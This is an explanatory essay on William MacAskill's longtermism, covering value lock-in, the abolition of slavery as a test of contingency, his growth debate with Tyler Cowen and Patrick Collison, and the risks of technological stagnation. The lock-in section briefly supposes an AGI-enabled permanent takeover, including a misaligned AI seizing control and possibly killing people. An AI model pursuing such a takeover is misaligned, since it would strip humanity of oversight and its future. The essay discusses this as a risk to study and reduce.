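# William MacAskill on growth, stagnation and AI: What We Owe the Future and after

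## Changing values and the danger of locking them in

William MacAskill is a Scottish philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their time and money. In August 2022, while an associate professor at Oxford, he published *What We Owe the Future*, a defence of longtermism for general readers. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is "a key moral priority of our time". In an interview that month with Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, MacAskill distinguished this view from "strong longtermism", which holds that the long-term future is the most important priority, and said he was less happy to defend the stronger view in public. He guessed that society spends perhaps 0.1% of its resources on safeguarding the future, and said that 1% would make him "a very happy man".

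The argument for longtermism has three premises: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and people alive today can make their lives go better. If humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, and keeps its present population, eighty trillion people are yet to come, or ten thousand for everyone now living. The third premise is the difficult one, because most of what people do today will leave no traceable effect in a century, let alone in a thousand centuries. A longtermist therefore needs some account of which effects last.

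People who accept longtermism also disagree about how to act on it. One strategy is to improve society broadly, through growth, better institutions or better values, so that it can better handle whatever comes. The other is to work on a specific danger or turning point, such as engineered pandemics or misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend). When MacAskill first heard, in 2009, that he ought to focus on existential risks, meaning risks of extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, he thought the idea "crackpot". For some time afterwards he suspected that even for the sake of the far future the best plan might be economic growth, education and the like. By 2022 he favoured "fairly specific and targeted things", as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Will MacAskill*, an interview from shortly before the book came out. His list included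 safe AI, preventing the worst pandemics and a third world war, promoting good values, and avoiding value lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future and can no longer be displaced. Promoting good values seems less targeted than the rest of the list, and the case for including it depends on how long a change in values can last.

### What makes a change matter in the long run

MacAskill thinks people can improve the long-term future either by making civilisation last longer, through preventing extinction or permanent collapse, or by making it better for as long as it lasts. The case for making it last longer relies on a disputed claim in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with creating new people: that it is a loss if someone who would have had a happy life never exists. Making civilisation better seems to avoid that dispute, because it concerns people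 who will exist anyway.

In his review of the book, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, the philosopher Michael Plant (2023) points out that a policy that affects the far future also changes which people will exist then, so no particular person ends up better off. MacAskill thinks a world with happier people in it is better, even if it is better for nobody in particular. Plant mainly objects that the book presents this view as uncontroversial, although many philosophers reject it.

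To compare possible changes, MacAskill uses a test with three factors. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, define significance as the average value that a state of affairs adds per unit of time, and persistence as how long the state of affairs lasts. Multiplying these gives the value of the whole. Contingency then measures how much of that value depended on a particular decision or event, given what would have happened otherwise. In short:

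value of an act = significance × persistence × contingency

Because the factors are multiplied, a very low score on one of them makes the product low. A cure for a disease might save millions of lives a year forever, but if a rival laboratory would have found it two years later, the discoverers can take credit for only two years of lives saved. MacAskill also gives economic growth a low score, because growth must eventually level off and speeding it up only makes it level off sooner.

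### The abolition of slavery

The book's main test case is the abolition of slavery, which MacAskill ranks among the most important moral changes in history. The debate is over whether abolition was inevitable. If slavery was bound to end once machines and wage labour made it unprofitable, the abolitionists only made it end sooner. MacAskill thinks a society with today's technology could have kept slavery.

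Part of his evidence is what abolition cost Britain. *Book Review* (Scott Alexander, 2022) reproduces the figures, which suggest that slavery was not about to end for economic reasons. Before abolition, British colonies produced more sugar than the rest of the world combined; afterwards the price of sugar in Britain rose by about half. The government paid slave owners £20 million, or 40% of the Treasury's annual spending. Enforcing abolition between 1807 and 1867 cost Britain almost 2% of its annual national income. The slave trade was not fading for lack of demand either, since traders took more Africans across the Atlantic in the 1820s than in any other decade except the 1780s.

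The Netherlands was in some sense the first modern economy, and MacAskill thinks the Industrial Revolution could easily have happened there. Yet Dutch petitions against slavery collected almost no signatures, and he finds little abolitionist feeling anywhere outside Britain, France and the United States. So a rich commercial society does not automatically produce an abolition movement. MacAskill gives part of the credit for the British movement to a small group of Quakers, especially Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century dwarf who lived in a cave and harangued other Quakers about slavery.

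MacAskill told Wiblin that, given modern technology, one might put the chance of abolition at 50/50, or even think it more likely than not that slavery would have survived. He offers this as a rough judgement. He also considers a middle position, on which abolition came as part of a wider movement towards liberalism, democracy and markets. He replies that technology probably did not need that movement, and that without it China or some other country would have reached present levels of technology, perhaps somewhat later, and with a very different morality.

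The Dutch case is decent evidence against a crude economic explanation of abolition, but much weaker evidence that slavery would otherwise still exist. Britain went on to press other countries to give up the slave trade, using treaties, bribes and the Royal Navy, so the later abolitions (Brazil's in 1888, Saudi Arabia's in 1962) do not show what those countries would have done on their own. Alexander accepts that the abolitionists made slavery end sooner, but doubts that widespread slavery would have lasted to 1950, or to today, without them.

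Plant is even more sceptical. In the movements for women's rights, gay rights and animal rights, many people seem to have had the same ideas at around the same time, which suggests a contingency of decades. If the early abolitionists brought the end of slavery forward by 300 years, which he considers generous, the contingency over a million-year future is 0.0003. If there was instead an even chance that slavery would have lasted the whole million years without them, it is 0.5. The second estimate is more than 1,600 times the first, and the historical record doesn't come close to settling which is more accurate.

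The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) makes a further complaint in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber. He notes that MacAskill barely explains the Haitian Revolution and does not mention Toussaint Louverture or Lincoln. MacAskill credits moral persuasion with ending slavery and gives little space to revolt, war and politics. His reason is that enslaved people resisted throughout history, so resistance alone cannot explain why a campaign succeeded in Britain in the early 1800s and in no earlier slave society. That is a fair point about Britain, but if revolts and wars could also end slavery, its end depended less on a few Quakers than MacAskill suggests.

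### Why technology is different

MacAskill thinks inventions are far less contingent than moral changes because useful technology makes its owners rich and powerful, which gives somebody a strong incentive to develop it. He told Patel that if only one of thousands of societies were growing, it would become the whole economy in the long run.

The ancient Egyptians had an early version of the steam engine, but many centuries passed before anyone built an industry on it. Historians debate whether ancient metalwork was good enough for a proper engine. The timing could therefore have varied by centuries or even thousands of years, but MacAskill is confident that if Britain had not industrialised in the eighteenth century, some other society would have done so eventually. Since the Industrial Revolution the delays have shrunk, and he finds it hard to name a technology that would not have arrived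 within decades of its actual date.

Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whose high-yielding crops helped to bring about the Green Revolution, sometimes gets credit for saving a billion lives. MacAskill estimates perhaps tens of millions, because similar crops would have followed soon afterwards without him. That is still an astonishing achievement for one person. MacAskill also looked for cases in which the world had got stuck with an inferior technology and found roughly none. Even the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, turned out to be based on claims by the inventor of a rival keyboard. And if QWERTY were worse, someone who expected to type for a million years would surely take the time to switch.

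No comparable pressure pushes societies towards good values. Most of the world's vegetarians live in India, where vegetarianism goes back thousands of years, and MacAskill wonders whether factory farming would exist on its present scale if the Industrial Revolution had started there. He suspects that much apparent moral convergence is one powerful culture exporting its habits. For example, monogamous societies were the exception for most of history, until colonial powers spread monogamy and other countries imitated them.

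### How AGI could lock values in

Even if MacAskill is right about all of this, slavery that survived until 2022 would not necessarily have lasted a million years. As long as values keep changing, a later campaigner like Benjamin Lay could help end slavery, and a later tyrant could bring it back. For today's values to matter on the longest timescales, they must eventually stop changing.

MacAskill thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could bring about such a point. He compares present-day society to molten glass. Many moral views compete, people can argue with anyone in the world, and it is not yet clear which views will win. One ideology might come to prevail worldwide by conquest, by outgrowing the others, or because a single country or company gets AGI first.

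In the past, even a victory on that scale would have been temporary. Rulers die, their successors have other ideas, and foreign rivals offer alternatives or invade. AGI could remove each of these sources of change. Rulers could hand power to AI systems that share their goals, or perhaps upload their own minds to computers. Digital rulers would not age, and they could copy themselves exactly onto new machines when the old ones failed. If their ideology already held everywhere, no rival would remain to displace it. "You've got immortal leaders and no competition," MacAskill told Patel, and he sees little reason for values to change again after that.

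MacAskill thinks that, as things turned out, Marx will not have much influence over the very long term. But if communism had prevailed in the twentieth century, formed a world government and then acquired advanced AI, it could have made its doctrine permanent. MacAskill also imagines second-century Romans developing AGI while they accepted slavery and gladiatorial games as normal. He thinks people today are better than the Romans but still very far from the best moral views, so even well-meaning people who locked in their present opinions would forfeit most of what the future could be. AI itself could create a close parallel to slavery, since AI systems are property now and, if digital minds ever become conscious, they will stay property by default.

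The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), doubts that immortality would lock values in. He argues that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change all the time, and that software deteriorates even though it doesn't age biologically. Immortals could also compete with one another, so immortality need not lead to a takeover. MacAskill gives a more detailed mechanism for lock-in in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A regime could store copies of the original AGI in several places and reload them from time to time to check whether later versions had drifted from the original goals. This partly answers the worry about drift, but it assumes that the regime can give an AGI the goals the regime wants in the first place. Human rulers could therefore lock in their values only if they solved the problem of aligning AI with its makers'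 intentions, and a takeover by misaligned AI would result from their failure to solve it.

In 2022 MacAskill told Patel that worldwide control of this kind within our lifetimes was not very likely but "seriously on the table", at "10% or something". He told Wiblin that the book's estimate for the chance of a misaligned AI takeover is around 3%, with even odds that such a takeover would involve killing people as well as disempowering them. In the book he also puts the chance of AGI within fifty years at "no lower than 10%" (p. 91, quoted in Eric Schliesser's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, 2022).

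That last figure is a minimum, and the others suggest that his actual estimate was well above it. If lock-in depends on AGI, a 10% chance of lock-in is consistent with a 10% chance of AGI only if AGI almost always leads to lock-in, which he does not believe. All three numbers are personal judgements from before the release of GPT-4. By 2023, that release had led Plant to call AGI "a very present concern".

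### Objections to the lock-in argument

MacAskill raises an objection that he says he does not often hear, which is that people may be strongly drawn towards moral truth whatever views they start with. If so, it matters little which values are dominant today. People ten thousand years from now will presumably have excellent chemistry and physics, and they might have excellent ethics too. In support of the objection, he adds that an advanced civilisation would have no factual errors left with which to excuse cruelty, and that in a very rich world altruists could cheaply bargain with selfish people for better treatment of others.

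He thinks good moral arguments do persuade people, but only weakly. They would win out only if there were a long period without catastrophes or races for control, and if the people in power wanted to find out where they were wrong. He knows of nobody who gained power and then hired moral philosophers to change their mind, but he knows of many who immediately imposed the ideology they already had. His point about rulers seems right. Moral progress might not need rulers to seek it, just as progress in chemistry did not, but under lock-in the rulers' views are the ones that count.

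MacAskill's remedy is a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from disaster and works out what is good before it does anything irreversible. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to protect such a period could freeze values itself. MacAskill raises a related worry in the book, which he calls the lock-in paradox, that people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Recognizing the paradox does not remove the danger Hanson describes, and much would depend on who designed the institutions.

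Schliesser's main objection is political. A paper MacAskill cites on lock-in describes most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up an institution and giving it the means to defend itself. Schliesser takes this to mean lock-in presupposes something close to world peace, which he calls a utopian thought, especially under the stress of climate change. He also denies that technology tends to make values uniform, since writing preserved ideas for thousands of years but also greatly increased their variety.

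However, values could be locked in without agreement. The book treats conquest as possibly the most likely way for one value system to become dominant. In the 2025 essay, MacAskill argues that lock-in doesn't require global unity either. A single country could use AGI to lock in its own values, which would last if the country later became dominant or kept a stable share of world power. Rival countries could also sign treaties and have AGI enforce them indefinitely. So Schliesser's objection works against one scenario but not against others. It does lower the stakes, because a country that locks in values only within its own borders determines only part of the future.

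Patel's objection is about time. On MacAskill's own account, an idea may need a century or more to get from a small group of advocates to general acceptance. If AGI is close, how can promoting better values pay off before the glass sets? MacAskill replied that moral change can now go much faster. Attitudes to gay rights shifted quickly by historical standards, and he thought the effective altruism movement might be growing by something like 30% a year. (At that rate it would grow about fourteenfold in a decade, though from a tiny base, and recruiting members is a long way short of changing a society's morals.)

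In his other reply, he conceded that anyone who thinks "the end of history" is ten years away should not try to promote better values broadly. He argued that the strategy still makes sense because there is a substantial chance that no such end comes this century, in which case it could be very valuable. It is reasonable to plan for both possibilities, but this means that the case for broad moral advocacy weakens as AGI is forecast to arrive sooner.

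If AGI is likely to arrive soon, the work still worth doing is on the moment of lock-in itself, including who controls AGI when it arrives and whether they leave room to change course. MacAskill treats AI safety as a question of values because a civilisation run by misaligned AI would still be a civilisation, but one governed by the AI's goals. Similarly, he thinks the largest long-run effect of a nuclear war may be to destroy most of the world's liberal democracies, so that the survivors eventually build AGI under a dictatorship. Longtermists usually focus instead on how likely such a war is to cause extinction.

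## Whether to speed up growth: MacAskill, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, disagree with MacAskill's low ranking of economic growth. Both care about the long run and take existential risk seriously, but they still think most people who want a better future should try to speed up progress.

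Cowen made his case in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), a short book published by Stripe Press that took him about twenty years to write. He defends a commitment to sustainable economic growth and to absolute human rights, which limit what anyone may do for the sake of growth.

### Cowen's case

The book starts from an old problem in economics. Almost every policy makes some people better off and others worse off, and economists have no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. Cowen thinks this problem doesn't arise when comparing a much richer society with a poorer one, such as Denmark today with Denmark in 1930, because life in the richer society is better for virtually everyone. So we can endorse whatever makes a society that much richer, which over a few generations means growth. In his summary of the book in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Cowen explains that wealth includes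 leisure and a sustainable environment as well as what GDP measures.

Small differences in growth compound. By Cowen's figures, if the United States had grown one percentage point less per year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's standard of living. Two extra percentage points of growth a year triple income in 55.5 years. Cowen also refuses to discount future well-being just because it is far off, so he counts these gains in full. MacAskill has little to object to so far.

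They disagree about what to do next. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Wiblin asked why anyone should focus on raising the growth rate when they could try to stop it from going to zero. Cowen replied that the word "sustainable" already covers survival, and that growth and stability usually go together, since a country that stays poor is likely to be conquered. He cut much of the material on existential risk from early drafts of the book because other authors had covered it, and he still endorses most of what effective altruists write about it. Nuclear weapons are "always the number one issue" for him, but he doesn't know what an ordinary person can do about them, whereas he thinks most people can do something for growth.

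Wiblin objected that people already have strong incentives to grow the economy, because they earn money from it. Cowen answered that too many people have become complacent and should take more chances. Even if he is right, one more person may not achieve more by starting a business than by working to prevent a war.

The word "sustainable" also doesn't settle how much danger is acceptable. In *what happens when we risk civilization itself* (Cato Unbound, 2019), Eli Dourado imagines a gamble with even odds of tripling the world's wealth or destroying civilisation. The expected gain is 50%, but he assumes Cowen would refuse the gamble. A society that refused every risk could hardly grow, though, so Cowen needs an intermediate level of caution, and Dourado asks him how to choose it.

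### How long civilisation has left

Because Cowen refuses to discount the future, he faces a difficulty. If civilisation could last for millions of years, the first priority should be to make sure that it does. In a seminar that Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments* summarises, Cowen listed this as one of the known issues with his argument. He said that existential risk far outweighs growth on extremely long timescales, and that his model works best for people who assume shorter ones.

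In a Stanford talk on the arguments against his own thesis, Cowen guessed that advanced civilisation has something like another 600 or 700 years. He recommended the transcript in Marginal Revolution's *Transcript of my Stanford talk on Stubborn Attachments* (2020). He argued that six centuries of faster growth would make the world much better, but that a future that short does not hold enough value to justify always playing safe. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Tyler Cowen*, also from 2020, he remembered the figure as 700 or 800 years and described it as half joking and half serious. He based it on the risk of war, which is small in any one year, but he thinks a major war will come eventually and wonders what happens once a nuclear weapon costs $50,000. He does not expect settlements in space to save us.

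Whether faster growth matters more than lower extinction risk depends on how long civilisation lasts, as a rough comparison shows. Suppose one policy raises growth from 2% to 3% a year, and another lowers the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. If civilisation has 600 years left and growth continues throughout, the growth policy makes the last generation about 350 times richer than it would have been, and the safety policy hardly matters. Now suppose civilisation has a million years left and reaches an economic ceiling early on. If faster growth brings the ceiling forward by a century, the gain is at most a hundred years of life at the ceiling, or 0.01% of the total, and the reduction in risk is worth at least as much.

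Even on the short horizon, though, being 350 times richer would not make people's lives 350 times better. When Wiblin asked whether technology could make life a hundred times better, Cowen doubted it and said "twice as good and quite a bit longer". If he is right, growth can improve each person's life only so much, while a collapse loses everything. Cowen's partial answer is that a richer world could also support more people and many values besides happiness. But compounding income makes the case for growth over caution look stronger than it is.

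The horizon is also open to challenge, and Cowen himself publicised one objection in Marginal Revolution's *The Moral Foundations of Progress* (2021), where he quotes a review of his book by the blog Applied Divinity Studies. The objection is that if humanity is equally likely to last a hundred, a thousand or a million years, nearly all the expected value lies in the million-year case. Even at a probability of 1%, that case contributes 10,000 expected years, about ten times the 990 from a 99% chance of a thousand years.

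Cowen's guess does not answer this objection, because it describes only the most likely outcome. In 2018 Wiblin asked him for the expected number of future people, and he replied with his "modal prediction", ten billion people for some centuries but not for 50,000 years. The expected number depends heavily on the unlikely long futures that a modal prediction leaves out. To dismiss them, Cowen would have to be almost certain that the yearly risk of civilisation ending never falls. If that risk stayed at about 0.15%, civilisation would last 650 more years on average, with only about one chance in five million of lasting 10,000. But if there is even a modest chance that humanity gets through its dangerous period and the risk then drops close to zero, long futures again account for most of the expected number.

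MacAskill divides his probability in this way among several futures for humanity. He told Wiblin in 2022 that humanity might last hundreds of thousands of years, hundreds of millions if it survives until the Earth is uninhabitable, or hundreds of trillions if it settles other stars. He also gives some probability to extinction within our lifetimes.

More fundamentally, Cowen distrusts this kind of reasoning. He compares it to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward overrides every ordinary concern, and he wants a principle "that works for humans on earth". Yet he reasons similarly when it suits his own case. He told Wiblin that even with a 37% chance that history goes backwards, the 63% chance of progress would dominate the calculation. Unlike the chance in Pascal's wager, 63% is not tiny. It remains unclear whether the chance of a very long future is tiny, since a half-joking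 estimate at Stanford can't establish that.

### Why growth must level off

MacAskill put his main objection directly to Cowen in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded that July. He said that growth may bring benefits for many centuries but will certainly have reached a plateau within 10,000 years. Speeding it up brings the plateau forward, while changing the values that guide the future, or ensuring there is a future, makes a difference "that really persists for all time".

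An economy that grows by 2% a year for 10,000 years becomes about 10⁸⁶ times larger. There are roughly 10⁶⁷ atoms within 10,000 light-years, which is as far as anyone could travel in that time, so each atom would have to support about 10¹⁹ (ten billion billion) times the present world's output. On the podcast MacAskill said 10⁸⁷ and "a trillion trillion" worlds per atom. The second figure is too high even on his own numbers, which give 10²⁰, but an error of that size doesn't change the conclusion.

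If economic value depends on how we arrange matter rather than how much of it we have, as it does with software and music, the limit to growth could be a long way off. It is much harder to believe that there is no limit, because each atom would eventually have to produce ten billion billion times the world's current output.

MacAskill raised a better reply on Cowen's behalf: nobody should be completely certain that growth will stop, and if it continued for 100 trillion years, nearly all value would lie in that scenario. He rejected this reply as "super brittle" and too improbable to act on. So MacAskill, too, refuses to let a remote possibility dominate the calculation. He can defend treating a long-lived civilisation differently from endless growth, since a long-lived civilisation breaks no known physical limit and endless growth seems to. But he has no exact rule for when a probability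 becomes too small to count.

Growth could run into physical limits within the 600 or 700 years Cowen has in mind. If humanity's energy use grew by about 2.3% a year, in roughly 400 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Cowen told Patel in 2020 that energy did not look like a binding constraint, but he also expects people to stay on Earth. If they do, growth could last that long only if most of it eventually came from getting more value out of each unit of energy. That is possible, but the case for six centuries of growth has to assume it.

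### Growth, institutions and culture

Cowen did not contest the plateau. He asked about "the simple response" that growth today produces better institutions, which reduce existential risk. He said that countries with poor growth records do not seem to have institutions that could fight off a real threat to humanity. This is a stronger argument than the one from compounding because, if growth helps civilisation through its most dangerous centuries, the benefit lasts long after growth has stopped.

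MacAskill called it a different argument and said that it would lead him to focus "less on growth per se". But he accepted much of it, agreeing that the future is hard to predict and that innovation, good institutions, democracy, liberalism, cooperation and trust have done a great deal of good over the past 200 years. He said that "at some margin" longtermists should push on these. He compared targeted work to an investor's attempt to beat the market, and thinks that longtermists probably can beat it for now. In his view, once they have used up their best specific opportunities, longtermism becomes closer to the common-sense aim of building a flourishing society.

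It is less clear that growth produces the institutions Cowen wants. Good institutions also cause growth, so the two would go together even if growth did nothing for institutions. Cowen acknowledged in 2020 that China is an awkward case for him, because it became less democratic as it became richer. The Soviet Union under Stalin is another awkward case. When Wiblin asked in 2018 whether people at the time should have welcomed its rapid growth, Cowen said that on balance it was a huge plus, because the Soviets stopped the Nazis. The same industrial growth also helped a dictatorship acquire nuclear weapons. Later models of growth and existential risk examine this tension formally.

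Wiblin's broader worry was that technology advances faster than people's wisdom in using it. Cowen thinks the opposite. By his estimate, new technology accounts for perhaps one percentage point of the world's yearly growth, and most of the rest comes from better management and institutions, as poorer countries adopt methods that already exist. But a country can get much better at running its factories without getting any better at controlling its weapons.

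Cowen told MacAskill that his biggest disagreement with effective altruism might be about emphasis. He said effective altruists spend their time on optimisation, debating how many chickens are worth a cow or which malaria programme is best. He would rather they improve institutions and management everywhere, which depends on culture and is much harder to measure. MacAskill largely agreed. He said that a movement full of technically trained people will tend to prefer technological fixes, and that reading history had convinced him that culture is enormously important. He described effective altruism as a cultural innovation that might do for moral progress what new habits of experiment did for science.

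He made two reservations. Technology can sometimes solve a political problem, as when lighting that kills viruses protects people from a deliberately released pathogen, and trying to do the most good does not require a metric for everything. He and Cowen still disagree about when to estimate value, as their exchange about opera shows. Cowen thinks that a network of companies performing *The Magic Flute* keeps ideals of liberty alive and has a very high return, though he never expects to measure it. MacAskill would at least estimate an upper limit by asking how many people one more production could reach and how much it could change their lives. He strongly suspects that this limit would be lower than the value of other uses of the money.

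### Collison on too much and too little progress

MacAskill and Collison seem never to have debated these questions in public, though each has commented on the other's outlook. Collison told Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of progress, that faster technological change is not always better, because at some point it puts too much strain on society. But he worries four or five times as much about too little progress as about too much. He says that too little has been the problem far more often in the past, and that many people's lives today are plainly worse than they could be.

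Collison also praised the work of people who study existential risk. But he suspects that humanity can deal with most such risks fairly effectively without redirecting large parts of society, and that generating enough progress will be harder.

In terms of budgets, this hardly conflicts with the 1% of society's resources that MacAskill hopes for. The two could agree on that 1% and still disagree about where a talented person should work. Collison's appeal to history is weaker for existential risks, which he partly concedes when he notes that they are a special case. The historical record is bound to contain many societies that made too little progress, but it can't include one whose progress destroyed humanity, because no historian would have survived to write about it.

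Collison's complaint about effective altruism resembles Cowen's. He compared the movement to a new metal detector that finds some metals very well and misses others. He thinks it recognizes the value of bed nets, but doubts that it would have led David Hume to write *A Treatise of Human Nature*. The worry is fair for charities that insist on measurable results. It applies less well to longtermists, whose critics more often accuse them of relying on guesses that nobody can check.

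### Whether anyone can predict what will help

When Patel raised the subject in 2022, MacAskill answered Cowen and Collison by name. As he understands them, they think that predicting the long-run effects of one's actions is "a mug's game", and that people should do more of what has consistently worked, such as advancing technology and growth. He admitted he had no decisive reply.

His evidence was that some things are quite predictable. Effective altruists had worried about pandemics well before the coronavirus and saw early that it would be serious, as did Cowen, he added. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, had held for decades. He expected AI models to keep getting larger and more powerful, and they have. He also thought it uncontroversial that people would soon be able to make viruses more destructive than any before.

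These are good examples of predicting a danger, but a targeted strategy also has to predict which actions reduce it. MacAskill proposed a test that covers both. He said the full answer might take a thousand years, but suggestive evidence could come much sooner. If longtermists make specific, measurable forecasts about AI or biotechnology and then clearly reduce certain risks, that favours his approach. If people who work on general progress make no such forecasts, but within ten years their work turns out to have produced things that are good for the long term, that favours Cowen and Collison. The forecasts about AI have gone well for MacAskill, but it is much harder to show that anyone's actions have made AI safer than it would have been.

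Cowen has since said in Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen*, a company podcast, that he expects AI to raise American growth from about 2% a year to 2.5%, and that he thinks the gains from using it in science could take ten years or more to arrive in many fields. Half a point is a large effect by his standards, since over 600 years it would make people nearly twenty times richer than they would otherwise be. But the economy would still grow in the ordinary way, with plenty of time for the benefits of better institutions to accumulate. If AI changes the world much faster, Cowen's advice would be much less appealing by his own reasoning, because there would be no long period of steady growth to improve.

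MacAskill also looks at the results of earlier attempts to help the distant future. In the 1860s the philosopher John Stuart Mill worried that Britain would run out of coal and leave its descendants poor. He greatly underestimated the supply of fossil fuels and did not foresee that innovation would let the economy move to other sources of energy. MacAskill thinks that keeping coal in the ground then would probably have done harm, since Britain burned too little for its effect on the climate to matter. As a Member of Parliament, Mill also campaigned for women's suffrage, a cause that still looks right today.

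MacAskill tentatively concludes that promoting good values is safer than acting on a specific forecast. He calls Mill's case one data point, and it does not clearly favour his side. Mill's mistake about coal was a targeted intervention based on a technical prediction, a description that also fits much work on AI and engineered pandemics. Continued innovation, which Cowen and Collison want more of, solved the problem. MacAskill told Cowen it was perhaps "more likely than not" that in a hundred years people would look back on today's worries about AI and bioweapons as he looks back on Mill's worry about coal. In his defence, he said that people now understand physics, social science and probability far better than Mill's generation did.

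### Robustly good actions

If a forecast has an even chance of looking foolish in a century, it makes sense to put some effort into what MacAskill calls robustly good actions, which would help whether or not the forecast comes true. He told Cowen that he would also build up resources that will be useful in a hundred years, such as more careful, impartial and altruistic thinkers.

His main example in *What We Owe the Future* is innovation in clean energy. It limits climate change, prevents deaths from air pollution now, and advances technology. It also leaves coal in the ground, where survivors could use it to industrialise again if civilisation collapsed. Mill wanted to save coal for future generations too, but by making his contemporaries go without. Cheap clean energy saves the coal and leaves people richer. Someone who rejects longtermism, or thinks MacAskill is wrong about AI, still has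 good reason to support clean-energy innovation.

Cowen could support clean energy as well. He told Wiblin that cutting air pollution makes people healthier and more productive, and he argues in his summary of *Stubborn Attachments* that the best way to help the distant future is usually to invest in good institutions and norms, because they will be useful in many possible futures. This is very close to MacAskill's idea of a robustly good action. But an action that helps in every scenario may not help much in the most dangerous one, and clean energy does almost nothing to stop a misaligned AI. MacAskill therefore uses it as a baseline and asks whether more targeted work can do better.

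## Why a long technological stagnation would be dangerous

*What We Owe the Future* has a whole chapter on stagnation, which is odd given MacAskill's view of growth. If faster growth only makes an eventual plateau arrive sooner, slower growth should only delay it, and that delay matters little over a million-year future.

MacAskill argues that the danger depends greatly on the level of technology at which progress stops. People can already build nuclear weapons and may soon be able to engineer terrible pandemics, but they have no reliable defence against either. If technology stopped improving now, every later generation would face the same dangers with the same poor defences, and one of those dangers could eventually end civilisation permanently.

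A Happier World, a video channel that summarises the book, imagines a society stuck with 1920s technology, which would have used up its fossil fuels and collapsed. But that society would have had no nuclear weapons. The danger of stagnation therefore depends on the level of technology at which progress stops, and MacAskill thinks today's level is a bad one to stop at.

MacAskill also worries about what values people would hold when stagnation ended. Without AGI to lock values in, a stagnant world's culture would keep changing for centuries, and the culture that restarted growth would shape what came next. He told Patel that today's values are probably better than average, so things would look worse after "a redraw". Slow growth may itself do harm, because people who expect no more wealth tend to guard what they have and fight over shares. The argument about values is weaker than the one about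 survival, because if today's values are as far from the moral truth as MacAskill believes, a few centuries of change could also improve them.

### Why progress might stall

The argument that progress will slow uses a very simple model:

rate of progress = population × share of people doing research × research productivity

Research productivity, the amount of progress a given amount of research produces, has fallen steeply. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and colleagues measured it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by dividing American productivity growth by research effort. They found that it had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Research effort rose more than twentyfold over the same period, yet growth slowed. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

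MacAskill extends the estimate back to 1800 in the end notes to *What We Owe the Future*. He calculates that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since then, while the most advanced economies have grown at a roughly steady rate. One explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Einstein transformed physics in 1905 while working as a patent clerk, but finding the Higgs boson took thousands of people and a collider that cost about $5 billion.

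Some economists reply that official figures miss recent progress, since a Google search is free and barely appears in GDP. MacAskill thinks the figures missed even more in the past, when people were getting telephones and running water for the first time.

According to Bloom and colleagues' figures, each doubling of technology requires about eight times as much research effort as the one before. MacAskill uses a more cautious factor of four, which the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner calculated for him from income per person. At that rate, if the number of researchers stayed fixed and one doubling took 10 years, the next three would take 40, 160 and 640 years.

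To keep growing at 2% a year under these conditions, a society must increase its research effort by about 4% a year. The United States spends about 3% of its GDP on research and development, and MacAskill thinks the true figure is somewhat higher. If it is 5% and the population stays the same size, research can expand at most twentyfold before it takes up the whole economy. At 4% a year, it would reach that limit in 76 years.

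### The shrinking supply of researchers

For two centuries population growth helped to supply the extra researchers, but it probably won't for much longer. MacAskill relies on a 2020 projection in *The Lancet* by Stein Emil Vollset and colleagues that world population will peak soon after 2050 and fall substantially by 2100. The United Nations expected population to keep growing, though more slowly, until the end of the century. In 2020 China's fertility rate may have dropped to 1.3 births per woman, and India's fell to 2.0, below the level that keeps a population steady. In *Population Flows and the Speed of History*, the economist Kuruc (2023) calls it "a deep fact" that people with more opportunities have few children, which would mean that prosperity will not bring the birth rate back up.

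Charles Jones showed in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) that, in standard models, growth eventually stops if the population keeps shrinking. Suppose the number of researchers falls by 0.5% a year. All future research would then add up to only 200 years' work at today's level. With MacAskill's factor of four, the square of the technology level rises in proportion to the total research done. If growth starts at 2% a year and today's technology level is 1, the square can never exceed 1 + 2 × 0.02 × 200 = 9. So technology would roughly double in the first century and never exceed three times its present level.

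MacAskill compares this future to a world in which all new technology comes from Switzerland, a country with inventive people but a small population.

Some historical evidence suggests that population size affects technological progress. The economist Michael Kremer compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another about 12,000 years ago. By 1500, the connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most people and the most advanced technology. Tiny Tasmania had some of the simplest technology, and its people had even stopped making bone tools. The comparison covers only a handful of regions, and they were not equally advanced to begin with.

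Patel objected that small groups have often achieved far more than their size would suggest, as in Athens, Venice or Bell Labs, the American laboratory whose researchers won several Nobel Prizes. MacAskill agreed that a good environment might make researchers ten times as productive, but he thinks such effects are small over the long run compared with those of a society's size and general culture. Baghdad's scientific golden age, for example, may have ended because politics began to reward theology instead.

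### How likely it is and how long it might last

In an endnote, MacAskill estimates a 35% chance that growth slows and tends towards stagnation over the rest of this century, a 30% chance that it speeds up, perhaps driven by AI, a 25% chance that it continues at about the present rate, and a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills billions of people. He thus considered stagnation the most likely outcome, although he warned that his numbers would probably change before the book was published. The 35% also includes many outcomes other than a standstill lasting many centuries.

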